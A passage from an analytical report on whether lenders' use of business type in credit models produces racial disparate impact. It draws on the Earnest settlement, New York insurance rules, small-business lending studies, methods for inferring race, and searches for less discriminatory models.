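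The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the agreement that closed the state's investigation, alleges that the variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones in both approvals and loan terms. It gives no figures for the gap. It also alleges that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. Earnest denied breaking any law and said it was settling to avoid the uncertainty of a court case.

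The state's press release, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), dates the settlement to 10 July 2025. Earnest must pay the $2.5 million and may not use the cohort default rate or a school's rank in any current or future model. It must also test its models for unequal results every year.

Of these variables, the cohort default rate is built most like an encoded business type. Earnest took a published default rate for a category and applied it to every member. A lender that scored trucking firms with the SBA's charge-off rate for trucking would be doing almost exactly the same thing.

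A school's default rate can also be high for reasons that have little to do with the school. The National Consumer Law Center's *Comments to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025) cite a 2024 survey in which 71% of white adults had $400 in emergency savings, compared with 47% of Hispanic adults and 43% of Black adults. Graduates with no savings are more likely to miss a payment after losing a job, however good their education was. Schools with many Black and Hispanic students could therefore have higher default rates than equally good schools with mostly white students. Cash reserves produced the difference between hair salons and accountants in the worked example in the same way.

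The settlement is weak evidence of how a court would treat business type, though. No judge considered whether the school rate helped to predict default among Earnest's own applicants, or whether the model would have done as well without it. People who refinance have usually finished their studies, so the lender can look at their earnings and payment record instead. A lender to an established firm can likewise look at its accounts. For a firm that has just opened, the sector's record may be among the few things the lender can use.

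Staff at Earnest also judged applicants by occupation. Until 2018 they could overrule the model, partly because they believed that certain careers, degrees and jobs predicted a high income. For example, they could give someone at a top law firm better terms than the score alone would justify. The state says that Earnest later designed another model, for new student loans, at least partly to reproduce the decisions made in refinancing. If so, that model could have learned the staff's preferences for some careers without anyone writing a rule. Similarly, a lender that trains a model on its loan officers' past decisions, instead of on repayment, could reproduce any bias those officers had against restaurants.

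Like a list of excluded industries, Earnest's other contested rule rejected applicants by category before considering whether they could repay. Until June 2023, the lender automatically turned down anyone who was neither a citizen nor a green card holder. The state alleged that this risked discrimination by national origin. The agreement bars Earnest from reinstating the rule and requires yearly tests of any other automatic rejection rules.

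### Occupation and education in New York car insurance

New York approached occupation differently, by regulating the category itself. Car insurers there sort new customers into price tiers, and some used a driver's job or education to do it. After investigating for several years, the state's Department of Financial Services concluded that this penalised people without degrees or in low-wage jobs. Its announcement, reprinted by InsuranceNewsNet as *DFS Announces Final Regulation and Agreements With Two Major Insurers*, says that better-educated drivers on higher incomes paid less "with no evidence that they are better drivers".

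A New York rule that took effect in March 2018 let car insurers use occupation or education only if they first satisfied the regulator that their rates weren't unfairly discriminatory. The New York Department of Financial Services based the rule on existing insurance law, which requires insurers to prove a reasonable relationship between a class of customers and the risk insured. The head of the state's insurance industry warned that the rule could raise premiums, Governing reported. Four companies that together insured most of the state's private cars, including GEICO, Liberty Mutual and Allstate, still complied, according to Insurance Journal (2018).

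The rule left a narrow exception for insurers that could link a line of work to losses without relying on income or the chance of unemployment, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacting New Regulations That May Cramp Personal Auto Writers*. An insurer might still charge more to a courier who drives all day, but it could not charge a cleaner more just because cleaners earn little.

New York has since gone further. Its latest budget prohibits car insurers from basing rates on occupation, education or home ownership, as Insurance Journal's *New York Proposes Rule to Require Prior Approval of Auto Insurance Rate* (2026) reports.

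Neither version requires the driver to belong to a protected group. White and Black cleaners have the same protection, because the test is whether cleaners as a class cost the insurer more. ECOA gives truckers no comparable protection. If a state wrote a similar rule for business loans, lenders could probably justify many sector penalties with their default records. But if the rule also had the narrow exception, and lenders had to link the trade to default without relying on the owners' cash reserves, the lender in the worked example would fail, since its hair salons default more often than its accountants only because more of them have low reserves.

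The comparison is imperfect because borrowers need money to repay a loan, whereas income has no obvious connection with how well someone drives. New York could therefore reasonably tell insurers to disregard income. A lender would have good reason to object if told to ignore reserves altogether, but not if told to measure them directly instead of guessing from the borrower's trade.

### The reasons a refused applicant receives

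ECOA requires a lender to give a refused applicant specific reasons. Amoco complied, citing "our previous credit experience in your immediate geographical area" in its letter to Cherry, and this allowed her to sue over ZIP codes. CompuCredit's customers had no such information when the company cut their limits.

The government accused Montgomery Ward of breaking the rule by giving vague or misleading reasons, citing factors it hadn't considered and leaving out factors it had. More than forty years later, the Massachusetts investigation found similar problems at Earnest and traced some of them to the software. Staff chose reasons from a drop-down menu, and some versions of the menu left out educational variables that the credit model used. When the true reason was missing, staff picked another one. Earnest also had a model that generated reasons automatically. When that model failed to produce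 one, an employee had to work out why the credit model had refused the applicant, but couldn't see how it had reached its result.

The same could easily happen with business type. Suppose a lender's model rejects a furniture repairer mainly because of its sector, but the lender's form lists only "insufficient cash flow" or "limited time in business" as reasons. The owner might spend a year building up cash and then be refused again. If the refusal letter instead gave "the repayment record of furniture retailers" as the reason, the owner could reply that the firm mostly repairs furniture and that the lender had used the wrong code. Owners and software often choose wrong codes, so an accurate reason would help correct the lender's data as well as inform the applicant.

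It is harder to give an accurate reason when hundreds of decision trees each use business type a little, alongside loan length and collateral. The Earnest settlement requires the company to use interpretable models and to have a way of checking each reason in each letter. Those terms bind only Earnest, but other lenders could adopt them voluntarily, and would have to decide whether a more accurate but less transparent model was worth the trouble of explaining it.

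### People and firms

Almost all these disputes are about individuals who wanted a gasoline card, a credit card, a student loan or car insurance. ECOA also covers business borrowers, and one brought a disparate-impact case in the 1990s. A car repair shop in Illinois had applied for $230,000, and the bank refused because the owner had been arrested five times, though never convicted as a result. The shop and its owner argued that asking about criminal history disproportionately excluded African-American men. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *A.B. & S. Auto Serv. v. South Shore Bank* records that the judge ruled for the bank in 1997 without a trial. But the disputed facts were about the owner's past, and a different type of business would probably have made little difference to the case.

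A company that issues thousands of low-limit credit cards can't investigate each customer, so it has some excuse for relying on categories. A bank considering a six-figure business loan can ask for tax returns, bank statements and contracts, so it has less need for the sector average, at least for firms with a few years of accounts. But firms vary more than cardholders do, and a restaurant's accounts may be hard to interpret without knowing how restaurants usually perform.

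Business type also has a more direct connection with repayment than most of these variables. Moving to another ZIP code wouldn't make Cherry more or less likely to pay for her gasoline, unless the move changed her job or her costs. A school may affect its graduates' earnings, but by the time they refinance, the lender can see those earnings directly. A builder's revenue, by contrast, falls in a recession because of what the firm sells. A lender defending business type could therefore offer an explanation that Amoco and Earnest would have struggled to match, and a court might accept a larger disparity because of it.

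The connection isn't always that direct, and the same variable can be causal in one case and not in another. Location may have little to do with whether someone will pay a gasoline bill, but it matters a lot to a café that depends on passing trade. Durand put proprietors of newsstands and hotels in the same category, though they probably had little else in common.

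## Evidence from small-business lending

The studies most relevant to business type measure racial gaps in small-business lending while holding the owner's industry constant. They compare, for example, Black-owned hair salons with white-owned ones. This is a good way to find out whether banks treat Black salon owners worse, but it misses any harm to Black owners from banks being strict with hair salons in general.

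### Refusals and interest rates from 1993 to 2003

Chen and colleagues used Federal Reserve surveys of small firms from 1993, 1998 and 2003, which recorded the owner's race, the firm's finances and the result of its latest request for credit. They matched these answers to the banks' financial reports and the firms' business credit scores. In the 3,355 linked observations, banks refused 49.0% of Black owners and 11.1% of white owners.

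The table shows how the gaps between Black and white owners changed as the researchers held more things constant.

| Held constant | Gap in refusals (percentage points) | Gap in interest rates (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.5 | 1.73 |
| The bank's size, profits, debts and bad loans | 36.2 | 1.73 |
| Also the firm's credit score, size, age, profits and similar traits, plus industry, state and year | 25.7 | 0.57 |
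| Also past bankruptcy and late payments | 24.4 | 0.55 |
| Also the individual bank, with industry and state effects that vary by year | 28.8 | 1.11 |

The gap in refusals falls by 10.5 points in the third row, which adds industry. But that row also adds the credit score, the firm's size and several other traits, so the table can't show how much of the fall is due to industry. The sample also has only about 150 Black-owned firms. The estimate of 28.8 points has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the increase in the last row means little.

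Industry alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large, since much of it remains among firms in the same industry. The owners' wealth does not explain it either. The gap was still 28.2 points with all the controls when Chen and colleagues added home equity and other net worth, which only the two later surveys recorded. It was wider among the firms with the worst credit scores (39.1 points) than among those with the best (20.1 points).

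Chen and colleagues attribute part of the gap to prejudice because it was smaller at banks that entered after states opened their markets to outside banks. The gap in refusals was 21 points at these newcomers and 36 points at established banks, even though newcomers know less about local firms and so would have more reason to use race as a rough guide to risk. This comparison doesn't show whether banks' attitudes to particular industries also held Black owners back.

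### Pandemic loans with no credit risk

The Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) provided more than $800 billion to small US firms during the COVID-19 pandemic. The government guaranteed the loans in full and set their size as a fixed share of payroll, but private lenders chose which firms to serve. Lenders would lose nothing if a borrower defaulted, so they had no reason to prefer one sector to another based on its repayment record.

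*Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) studied 4.18 million of these loans. It compared banks with fintech lenders, which take applications online and process them largely by software. Fintechs made 17.4% of all the loans but 53.6% of those to Black-owned firms. Black-owned firms received 26.5% of fintechs' loans and 3.3% of small banks' loans.

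The researchers then examined how far other differences between firms could explain this pattern. The table shows how much more likely Black-owned firms were than other firms to get their loan from a fintech.

| Held constant | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.7 |
| Week of approval | 26.0 |
| Week and loan size | 23.2 |
| Week and ZIP code | 20.7 |
| Week and industry (three-digit NAICS code) | 21.9 |
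| Week, legal form and whether the firm had employees | 22.4 |
| All of these | 12.1 |

When industry is the only variable added to the week of approval, the gap falls from 26.0 to 21.9 points, or by about a sixth. ZIP code has a slightly larger effect.

The estimate has two weaknesses as evidence about business type. It concerns the kind of lender that served each firm, so it doesn't show how many Black owners failed to get a loan. Also, for most firms the researchers had to predict the owner's race from name, location and industry. An owner with an ambiguous name was therefore more likely to be classified as Black in an industry with many Black owners. This probably exaggerates the link between race and industry, and therefore the effect of controlling for industry.

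Howell and colleagues suggest that banks may prefer trades with formal accounts, which would help explain why industry mattered even without credit risk. Fintechs had software that could read documents such as handwritten payroll slips, which gave them an advantage in trades with less formal bookkeeping, where more of the owners are Black. If banks do prefer trades with formal accounts, the 4.1 points that disappear with the industry control partly reflect that preference. A regulator looking for disparate impact would want to count those points.

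Some firms applied through Lendio, an online marketplace that sent about 280,000 completed PPP applications to banks and fintechs more or less at random. Applicants couldn't choose the lender, so differences in where owners prefer to apply can't explain the results. Conventional lenders were 3.9 percentage points less likely to lend to Black-owned firms than to similar firms with other owners, while fintechs showed no racial gap. When an application went to a conventional lender, Black-owned firms were also 5.8 percentage points more likely to end up with no PPP loan from any lender.

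The researchers also followed 20 small and medium-sized banks that automated their PPP lending. The share of these banks' loans that went to Black-owned firms rose by 6.0 percentage points relative to banks that didn't automate, from a starting level of 4.4%. After controlling for industry, loan size, ZIP code and other factors, the increase was 4.3 points. Automation seems to have helped partly by making small loans worthwhile for banks and partly by removing human bias. The evidence for bias is that the effect was larger in areas with more racial animus, by several of the measures used.

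This is good evidence that software can reduce discrimination in processing applications. We can learn little from it about credit models that use business type, because the PPP software checked payrolls and documents and didn't need to predict default. A bank could remove prejudiced staff from the process and still use a model that penalises hair salons.

### Matched pairs at bank branches

Another way to isolate the effect of race is to send similar people of different races to the same bank. The CFPB's *Matched-Pair Testing in Small Business Lending Markets* (2024) describes 50 such tests, which the bureau and the Justice Department carried out in 2023 in Nassau County, New York, and Fairfax County, Virginia. In each test, a Black tester and a white tester of the same sex visited the same branch on different days. They posed as owners of similar small firms, typically with credit scores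 above 700, and asked about borrowing less than $100,000. The Black tester always had slightly better finances on paper.

The visits covered 23 banks. The main results were:

| Outcome | White testers | Black testers | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement to apply, from a checklist (0 to 16) | 9.56 | 8.80 | 0.03 |
| Encouragement to apply, tester's own rating (1 to 7) | 5.79 | 5.19 | 0.04 |
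| Bank raised a product the tester hadn't asked for | 39% | 59% | 0.02 |
| Bank discussed a product the tester had asked for | 98% | 94% | 0.16 |
| Pieces of business and credit information requested | 4.81 | 4.75 | 0.43 |

The unrequested products included business credit cards and loans secured on a home, which usually suited these borrowers less well. In one pair, a banker told the Black tester that his firm was too small for any of the bank's loans but encouraged the white tester, whose firm was the same size, to apply for a credit line.

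The p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is. A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if race made no difference, and the CFPB counted only gaps in the direction it had predicted. Counting gaps in either direction would double the p-values, and only one result in the table, the one for unrequested products, would stay below the usual 5% threshold. The CFPB also warns against generalising from two counties. On the other hand, the testers were all strong applicants, and the CFPB cites earlier research in which marginal applicants faced more discrimination. That fits Chen and colleagues' finding of a wider gap among firms with poor credit scores.

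The two firms in each pair were in comparable industries, so business type can't explain differences in how banks treated them. For the same reason, the tests can't show whether banks discouraged both testers because of their trade. To test that, the CFPB could have sent two testers of the same race with the same finances and different trades. The results would show whether banks treat some owners worse because of their sector before they apply, though such a difference would not be unlawful in itself.

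### Included-variable bias

Statisticians usually worry about *omitted-variable bias*, which comes from leaving a relevant factor out of a comparison. If Black owners have less cash than white owners and lenders consider cash, a study without data on cash will overstate the effect of race on refusals. The opposite mistake, *included-variable bias*, is to hold constant the factor that produces the unequal results.

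The legal scholar and economist Ian Ayres illustrated this problem with *Griggs*, the case about the employer that required a high-school diploma. Comparing Black and white applicants with the same level of education would probably remove much of the gap in hiring, because the diploma requirement caused that part of the gap. *Brief of Ian Ayres as Amicus Curiae in Support of Respondent* (Ayres 2014), written for the Supreme Court case that later upheld disparate-impact claims in housing, argues that such a result helps the person suing, even though it might seem to clear the employer, because it measures how much harm the requirement did.

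The same reasoning applies to the PPP study, where industry accounts for 4.1 points of the gap. A regression can't show whether the lenders have a good justification for that part.

The choice of controls therefore depends on the kind of discrimination under investigation. In a disparate-treatment case, the analyst wants to know whether race itself influenced the decision, and should hold constant everything else that might have. That includes factors the lender used without good reason, since an unjustified rule applied equally to everyone isn't disparate treatment. In a disparate-impact case about lending, according to Ayres, tests "need only include controls for attributes that are plausibly business justified".

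Even in tests for disparate treatment, controlling for many variables can hide discrimination. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, give the example of redlining. A study that compared Black and white borrowers in the same neighbourhood would find no discrimination, because the banks discriminated by choosing which neighbourhoods to lend in. Similarly, a study that controlled for industry would miss discrimination by a bank that chose which sectors to lend to in order to avoid Black owners.

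Ayres's rule is difficult to apply to business type because a lender can point to large differences in default rates and argue that using the variable is plausibly justified. If the analyst accepts this and controls for business type, the gap may disappear at the first stage of the case, before the lender has had to prove anything. But if the analyst leaves it out, the lender will object that the comparison ignores risk. It seems fairer to report the gap with and without the control and leave the question of justification to a later stage.

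Jung and colleagues offer a way to avoid choosing controls one by one. Their method, *risk-adjusted regression*, has three steps:

1. Use everything the decision-maker knew about each applicant, including race and possible proxies, to estimate the applicant's risk μ.
2. Compare decisions between groups while holding only μ constant:

   P(refusal) = logit⁻¹(θ + g(μ))

Here logit⁻¹ converts a logistic-regression score into a probability, and g is a flexible curve for how refusals rise with risk. The number θ is zero for the comparison group. A positive θ for another group means the lender refuses its members more often than equally risky applicants from the comparison group. The third step is to check how much the result would change if the decision-maker had also seen something that the data leave out.

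Business type can then influence the comparison only as far as it predicts default. Ayres had suggested including doubtful variables but capping their weights, and Jung and colleagues point out that any particular cap would be hard to defend. Their method uses data on past outcomes to set the cap.

In the worked example of personal and professional services, the result after adjustment depends on what the lender knows:

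| Held constant | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 points |
| Sector | 0 points |
| Risk, if the lender knows only the sector | 0 points |
| Risk, if the lender also has data on reserves but ignores them | 19 points |

In the last row, risk depends only on reserves, so the figure averages the gaps among firms with low reserves (31% of applicants) and among the rest:

0.31 × 23.9 + 0.69 × 17.3 = 19.3 points

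If the lender has the bank balances on file, the unadjusted gap of 30 percentage points overstates the disparity, because group B has more firms with low reserves, and the gap of zero within sectors understates it. (Jung and colleagues measure the difference in odds instead of percentage points.) If the lender never collected the balances, their method finds no disparity, since the lender treated applicants with the same estimated risk alike. The method doesn't count a lender's failure to collect information as a disparity, even if the information would have cost little to get.

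Jung and colleagues tried the method on 2.2 million police stops in New York. After adjusting for the chance that a person was carrying a weapon, they found larger racial disparities in searches than a standard regression with every available control did. Business lending could produce the same pattern, but the size of the difference can't be estimated from police data. The first step is also harder in lending because the outcomes of refused applicants are missing. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact*, a later version of the work by Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, calculates the range in which the true disparity must lie, given an assumed average error in the estimates of risk.

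An older method, proposed by the economist Gary Becker, compares the repayment of approved loans without using controls. If Black borrowers repay more often than white ones, the lender has probably held them to a higher standard. In the worked example, this *outcome test* shows no sign of a higher standard, because approved firms default equally often in both groups.

The outcome test can also indicate discrimination where there is none. Jung and colleagues imagine a bank that approves anyone at least 90% likely to repay. The white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and the Black applicants either 99% or 50%. The bank applies the same threshold to everyone, but its Black borrowers repay more often, so it appears to have held Black applicants to a higher standard.

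Omitted-variable bias is a danger in studies of small firms because cash matters so much to them and few datasets record it. Howell and colleagues had bank statements for about 170,000 PPP borrowers. The median Black-owned firm took in $11,636 a month, compared with $87,949 for the median white-owned firm. A 2019 JPMorgan Chase Institute report, cited by the CFPB, found that most small businesses had less than 14 days of cash in hand in 90% of majority Black and Hispanic communities, compared with 35% of majority white communities. Chen and colleagues controlled for assets, profits and wealth but not for cash in the bank, so some of the gap they still found could reflect low cash reserves that the banks could see.

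### Guessing the owner's race

Small-business lenders have generally not recorded owners' race, so regulators and researchers usually infer it. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), estimates race from how common the owner's surname is in each racial group and the racial make-up of the owner's neighbourhood. It works poorly for Black Americans because many share surnames with white Americans, largely as a legacy of slavery.

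In *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023) compared BISG's predictions with the race that PPP borrowers had reported themselves. For every Black owner BISG identified correctly, it made more than two errors, either missing a Black owner or labelling someone else as Black. The correlation between BISG's label and the owner's self-reported race was 0.52.

They also built a measure from LinkedIn photographs. Software classified each owner as Black or not, and people checked the results. The measure had a correlation of 0.87 with owners' own answers. They applied it to loan applications made through Lendio between 2017 and 2019 and found that the approval rate was 2.3 percentage points lower for Black applicants than for others. When they used BISG instead, the gap appeared to be 1.3 points, an underestimate of 43%.

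Errors shrink a gap because they mix the groups together. Suppose an analyst of the worked example put a quarter of each group in the wrong one, at random:

Labelled A: 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 50% = 72.5%

Labelled B: 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 80% = 57.5%

The measured gap would be 15 points, half the true gap. The adverse impact ratio would rise from 0.625 to 0.79, just under the 80% rule's threshold.

Greenwald and colleagues found that BISG's errors aren't random. It tended to mislabel people as Black in poorer areas with larger Black populations, and to miss Black owners in richer, whiter ones. A lender that wants to satisfy a regulator who uses BISG can therefore approve more applicants with "Black" surnames and addresses, whatever their race, and leave the true gap almost unchanged. Banks and other conventional lenders tended to look better under BISG than they were, while fintechs tended to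 look worse. The researchers can't tell whether conventional lenders aimed for this result.

The photographs are also limited to owners whose LinkedIn profiles mentioned the firm, which probably excludes more truckers and hairdressers than consultants. The sample may therefore be least reliable for the trades where a sector penalty would matter most.

Adding more information improves predictions of an owner's race. In held-out data from Howell and colleagues' PPP study, 84% of the owners whom the model labelled as Black had described themselves that way. But the model also used industry, which is a poor input for studying business type because the results will partly repeat any assumption that owners in a certain trade are more likely to be Black. Using only names and addresses produces more errors but avoids this circularity.

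### What the section 1071 data could show

Congress tried to solve the problem in 2010. Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law passed after the 2008 crisis, required the CFPB to make lenders collect data on applications from small firms, including the race, ethnicity and sex of the owners. The banking industry resisted, and the bureau didn't issue a final rule until March 2023.

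In May 2026 the CFPB adopted a narrower version of its rule on collecting small-business lending data. Lenders must still report the firm's NAICS code and the owners' demographic details, but no longer have to report the price of a loan or the reasons for a refusal. Collection starts in 2028. A separate 2026 rule removed disparate impact from Regulation B, so state officials and researchers may have more use for the data than federal examiners will.

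Section 1071 itself requires lenders to report their decision on each application. Together with the NAICS code, this would let an analyst divide a racial gap in approvals into two parts, one from the groups' different mixes of sectors and one from different treatment within sectors:

gap = Σ (sᴬ − sᴮ) × ā + Σ s̄ × (aᴬ − aᴮ)

For each sector, sᴬ and sᴮ are the shares of group A's and group B's applications that come from that sector, and aᴬ and aᴮ are the two groups' approval rates in it. A bar over a letter means the average of the two groups' values.

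In the worked example, 80% of group A's firms and 50% of group B's are in professional services, and the rest are in personal services. Another lender with the same mix of applicants might approve 80% of group A's professional-service firms and 70% of group B's, and 40% of group A's personal-service firms and 30% of group B's. Its overall approval rates would be 72% for group A and 50% for group B, a gap of 22 percentage points.

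Sector mix: 0.30 × 75% − 0.30 × 35% = 12 points

Within sectors: 0.65 × 10% + 0.35 × 10% = 10 points

A study that controlled for sector would report only the 10 points and omit the other 12. Researchers could use the section 1071 data to calculate both parts for each large lender, based on owners' self-reported race. They could also see which sectors a lender refuses most often, regardless of who owns the firms.

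The 12-point difference would not prove that the lender's model penalises personal services firms, because those firms might be younger or have less collateral. A model without business type might then refuse them just as often. The reasons for refusal could have helped to separate these explanations, if the lender reported them honestly, but the 2026 rule drops them from the data.

Without prices, the data will also not show when lenders approve everyone but charge some sectors more. Chen and colleagues found a racial gap in interest rates that approval data alone would not have shown. Black owners who got a loan paid 1.73 percentage points more in interest than white owners, and between 0.55 and 1.11 points more with the full sets of controls.

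The data won't show whether borrowers repay. An analyst could find that a lender refuses half of its trucking applicants, but would need other records to judge whether trucking's default rate justifies the refusals. The first step of Jung and colleagues' method would also be impossible without repayment records.

Broad industry codes would also hide differences in how lenders treat related businesses. With three-digit codes, which Howell and colleagues used, a lender that treats dentists well and physicians badly would appear to treat both about average. Longer codes would reveal the difference but might make individual firms easier to identify in published data.

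Finally, the data omit owners who never apply. Chen and colleagues report that 57.4% of Black owners had either been refused credit in the previous three years or not applied for fear of refusal, compared with 18.2% of white owners. The CFPB's testers were also discouraged at this early stage. A trucker who reads on a bank's website that it doesn't lend to trucking firms won't apply either, so a complete ban on lending to a type of business could produce no recorded refusals.

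## Justifying the variable and looking for a less discriminatory model

Once a borrower has shown that a lender's penalty for a sector causes a disparity, the lender has to justify the penalty. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) explains that courts in credit cases have accepted a practice only if it helps to judge whether applicants will repay. In the Illinois car repair shop's case against South Shore Bank, the judge asked for "a manifest relationship to the creditworthiness of the applicant". A federal court in Massachusetts later refused to let a mortgage lender blame "market forces" for giving Black borrowers worse terms than white ones.

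A lender can therefore charge trucking firms more because they default more often. But if the higher price falls mainly on a protected group, the lender can't defend it by pointing out that truckers have few other banks to borrow from and will pay it.

*Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* quotes an example from the old commentary on Regulation B. A minimum income for an overdraft might exclude more women and minority applicants, but a lender could probably keep the rule if it could demonstrate that income was related to creditworthiness "for the level of credit involved". That condition matters for business type because the SBA's charge-off rates describe loans that run for years, so a lender would have trouble using them to defend a penalty on a three-month credit line.

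### How much business type adds

Business type may add little for a lender that already knows a firm's age, cash flow and payment history. In the worked example of personal and professional services, where default depends only on cash reserves, business type alone gives an AUC of 0.59, which is 0.09 above chance. Reserves alone give 0.64, and adding business type does not improve on that.

Real trades differ in more than their reserves, so the true figure is probably above zero. Rikkers and Thibeault (2011), in *Default prediction of small and medium-sized enterprises with industry effects*, found that industry was a significant predictor of default. Separate models for each industry did only slightly better than one general model that included industry, except in services, where the separate model did much better. *Checking account activity and credit default risk of enterprises* (2017)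 also found clear differences between sectors. In its data, a firm's checking account activity predicted default better than the financial ratios banks traditionally use.

The closest measurement is in *Sharpening the Focus* (Howell, Matsumoto and Cochran, 2025), which studied about 38,000 small-business loans from two online lenders. The baseline model already included credit score, firm age and industry, according to the study's fact sheet (FinRegLab, 2025). Adding data from bank statements raised the AUC by 0.011 overall, by 0.015 for owners with low credit scores and by 0.023 for owners with low scores and young firms.

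These figures measure how much cash flow data improves a model that already includes industry. A lender defending business type needs to know how much industry improves a model that already includes cash flow, and no published study appears to report this. The lender could find out by training the same kind of model with and without business type and comparing the two on loans not used to train either. It should repeat the comparison for young firms, since business type may be worth keeping for firms with little history and not for the rest. The two online lenders' data can't be used to test this for start-ups, because both lenders required at least a year in business.

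The size of the improvement matters too. A gain of 0.001 in AUC would be a poor reason to refuse one protected group much more often than another, even if the gain were statistically significant.

### Changing the rule in the worked example

Suppose the lender in the worked example starts to collect bank statements and approves every firm with adequate reserves, whatever its sector. It now approves 78% of group A and 60% of group B:

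Adverse impact ratio: 60% / 78% = 0.769

The default rate among approved firms falls from 6% to 5%, and the lender makes 1,380 loans instead of 1,300. The ratio is still below 0.80 because 40% of group B's firms have low reserves, compared with 22% of group A's.

The table compares this rule with other ways to change the model. The last column gives profit as a multiple of what the lender earns on one repaid loan. The calculation assumes the lender breaks even at its 10% cutoff, so one default costs as much as nine repaid loans earn.

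| Rule based on | Approved, group A | Approved, group B | Adverse impact ratio | Default rate | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business type | 80% | 50% | 0.625 | 6.0% | 520 |
| Nothing, or one broad "services" sector | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 8.1% | 380 |
| Business type, with group held constant | 80% | 50% | 0.625 | 6.0% | 520 |
| Cash reserves | 78% | 60% | 0.769 | 5.0% | 690 |

Dropping business type removes the disparity but costs the lender 27% of its profit, so the lender could argue that this rule meets its need less well. The result is also sensitive to the average risk. Every applicant is assigned the average of 8.1%, and if it had been 10.1%, the lender would have refused them all. In a real model, other inputs would remain, and some of them would act as proxies for business type.

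Merging sectors into a broader one has the same effect here because the example has only two. In practice, a lender could merge some sectors and keep others separate. If physicians and dentists shared a code, physicians would gain and dentists would lose. Whether merging narrows a gap between protected groups depends on who owns the firms in the merged trades.

Holding group constant, as Pope and Sydnor propose, changes nothing in the example because the two groups default equally often within each sector. Where it does make a difference, it works only if each sector has owners from more than one group. Lam (2024), in *Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference*, gives the example of historically Black colleges. Few white students attend them, so a model can't separate the effect of the college from the effect of race. The beauty salons in the invented eastern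 district, where immigrants from one country own 18 of the 20, would cause the same problem. Lam advises removing or replacing such values and keeping the rest of the variable.

Other methods weaken the link between a whole model's predictions and group membership. Reweighing gives some past loans more influence in training so that group and repayment are no longer associated. Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to predict the applicant's group from the first model's predictions, and penalises the first model when the second predicts well. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) tested both methods on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. A logistic regression had an adverse impact ratio of 0.67, and a more accurate neural network had a ratio of 0.58. Reweighing raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 0.011.

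Alcarva considers that a small loss, but it is as much as the two online lenders gained from cash-flow data, so a lender might disagree. The results also cover whole models, so they don't show how much of the improvement a lender would get from treating business type alone.

In the worked example, replacing business type with reserves is the only change that raises both the ratio and the profit. This gain is possible only if the lender can observe reserves. A new firm has no bank statements, and an established one may keep its cash in an account the lender never sees.

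If the statements misclassify even 10% of the firms with low reserves and 10% of the others, the lender approves 72.4% of group A and 58% of group B, and the default rate rises to 5.5%. Random errors also narrow the gap between the groups' approval rates. This raises the adverse impact ratio to 0.80, so the less accurate rule passes the 80% test that the more accurate one failed.

Business type also becomes useful again for predicting default. Among firms that seem to have adequate reserves, 7.1% of those in personal services default, compared with 5.1% of those in professional services, because more of the personal-service firms actually have inadequate reserves. A lender with poor data on its applicants therefore has a better defence for using business type than a lender with good data, which unfortunately gives lenders an incentive not to improve their data.

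### Searching among many models

Real credit models have many inputs, and nobody can list every possible rule in a table. But it is often possible to train many models that predict about equally well and approve different people. Researchers call this *model multiplicity*, and a search for a less discriminatory model makes use of it:

1. Choose a measure of performance, a measure of disparity and the amount of performance, if any, that the lender is willing to give up.
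2. Train many models. They can differ in their random starting point, the sample of past loans, the type of model or the inputs. One might use two-digit industry codes, and another might use bank balances in place of business type.
3. Test each model on loans left out of training, plot performance against disparity, and discard the models that perform too badly.
4. From the rest, choose the model with the smallest disparity and test it again on fresh loans, because the winner of any contest has usually had some luck.

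The choice of performance measure in the first step can decide the outcome. In the worked example, approving everyone is the least profitable rule but the most accurate, because most firms repay. It gives the right decision for 92% of applicants, compared with 70% for the reserves rule and 65% for the sector rule.

*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) avoids this problem by tracking two kinds of error. An alternative must not refuse a larger share of the applicants who would repay, or approve a larger share of those who would default, than the original rule does. The sector rule refuses 34% of the firms that would repay and approves 48% of those that would default. The reserves rule lowers these figures to 29% and 43%, so it meets both conditions. Approving everyone fails the second condition, because it approves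 100% of the firms that would default.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) requires an alternative to be at least as accurate for each group, and provides a statistical test of whether such an alternative exists. If all errors count equally, the reserves rule narrowly fails this requirement, because it makes 226 wrong decisions in group A and the sector rule makes 224. If the lender compares profit instead, the reserves rule is more profitable in both groups.

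Gillis and colleagues developed a method that searches every possible linear model, meaning a model that adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a cutoff. The method can therefore prove that no better linear model exists, which a lender could use in its defence. They ran 18 audits on three public datasets, with two kinds of starting model and three sets of market conditions. They found an alternative with a smaller disparity in all 18, and the improvement held on fresh data in 15. In a dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO, one alternative reduced the gap in wrongful refusals from 13.9 to 3.3 percentage points.

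However, that gap was between people with short credit files and people with long ones, which are not protected groups. One of the other datasets is used to predict income, not repayment. A proof that no better linear model exists applies only to the inputs in the data, so it doesn't rule out a better model that uses bank balances the lender never collected.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) warn in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that a borrower can always find a model that looks better on past data. For example, an absurd rule could approve every new applicant but only those past applicants who are known to have repaid. It would be perfectly accurate on the past data and show no disparity among new applicants. They would therefore require that an alternative can "reasonably" be expected to do better on future applicants, a standard that leaves some discretion to the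 judge.

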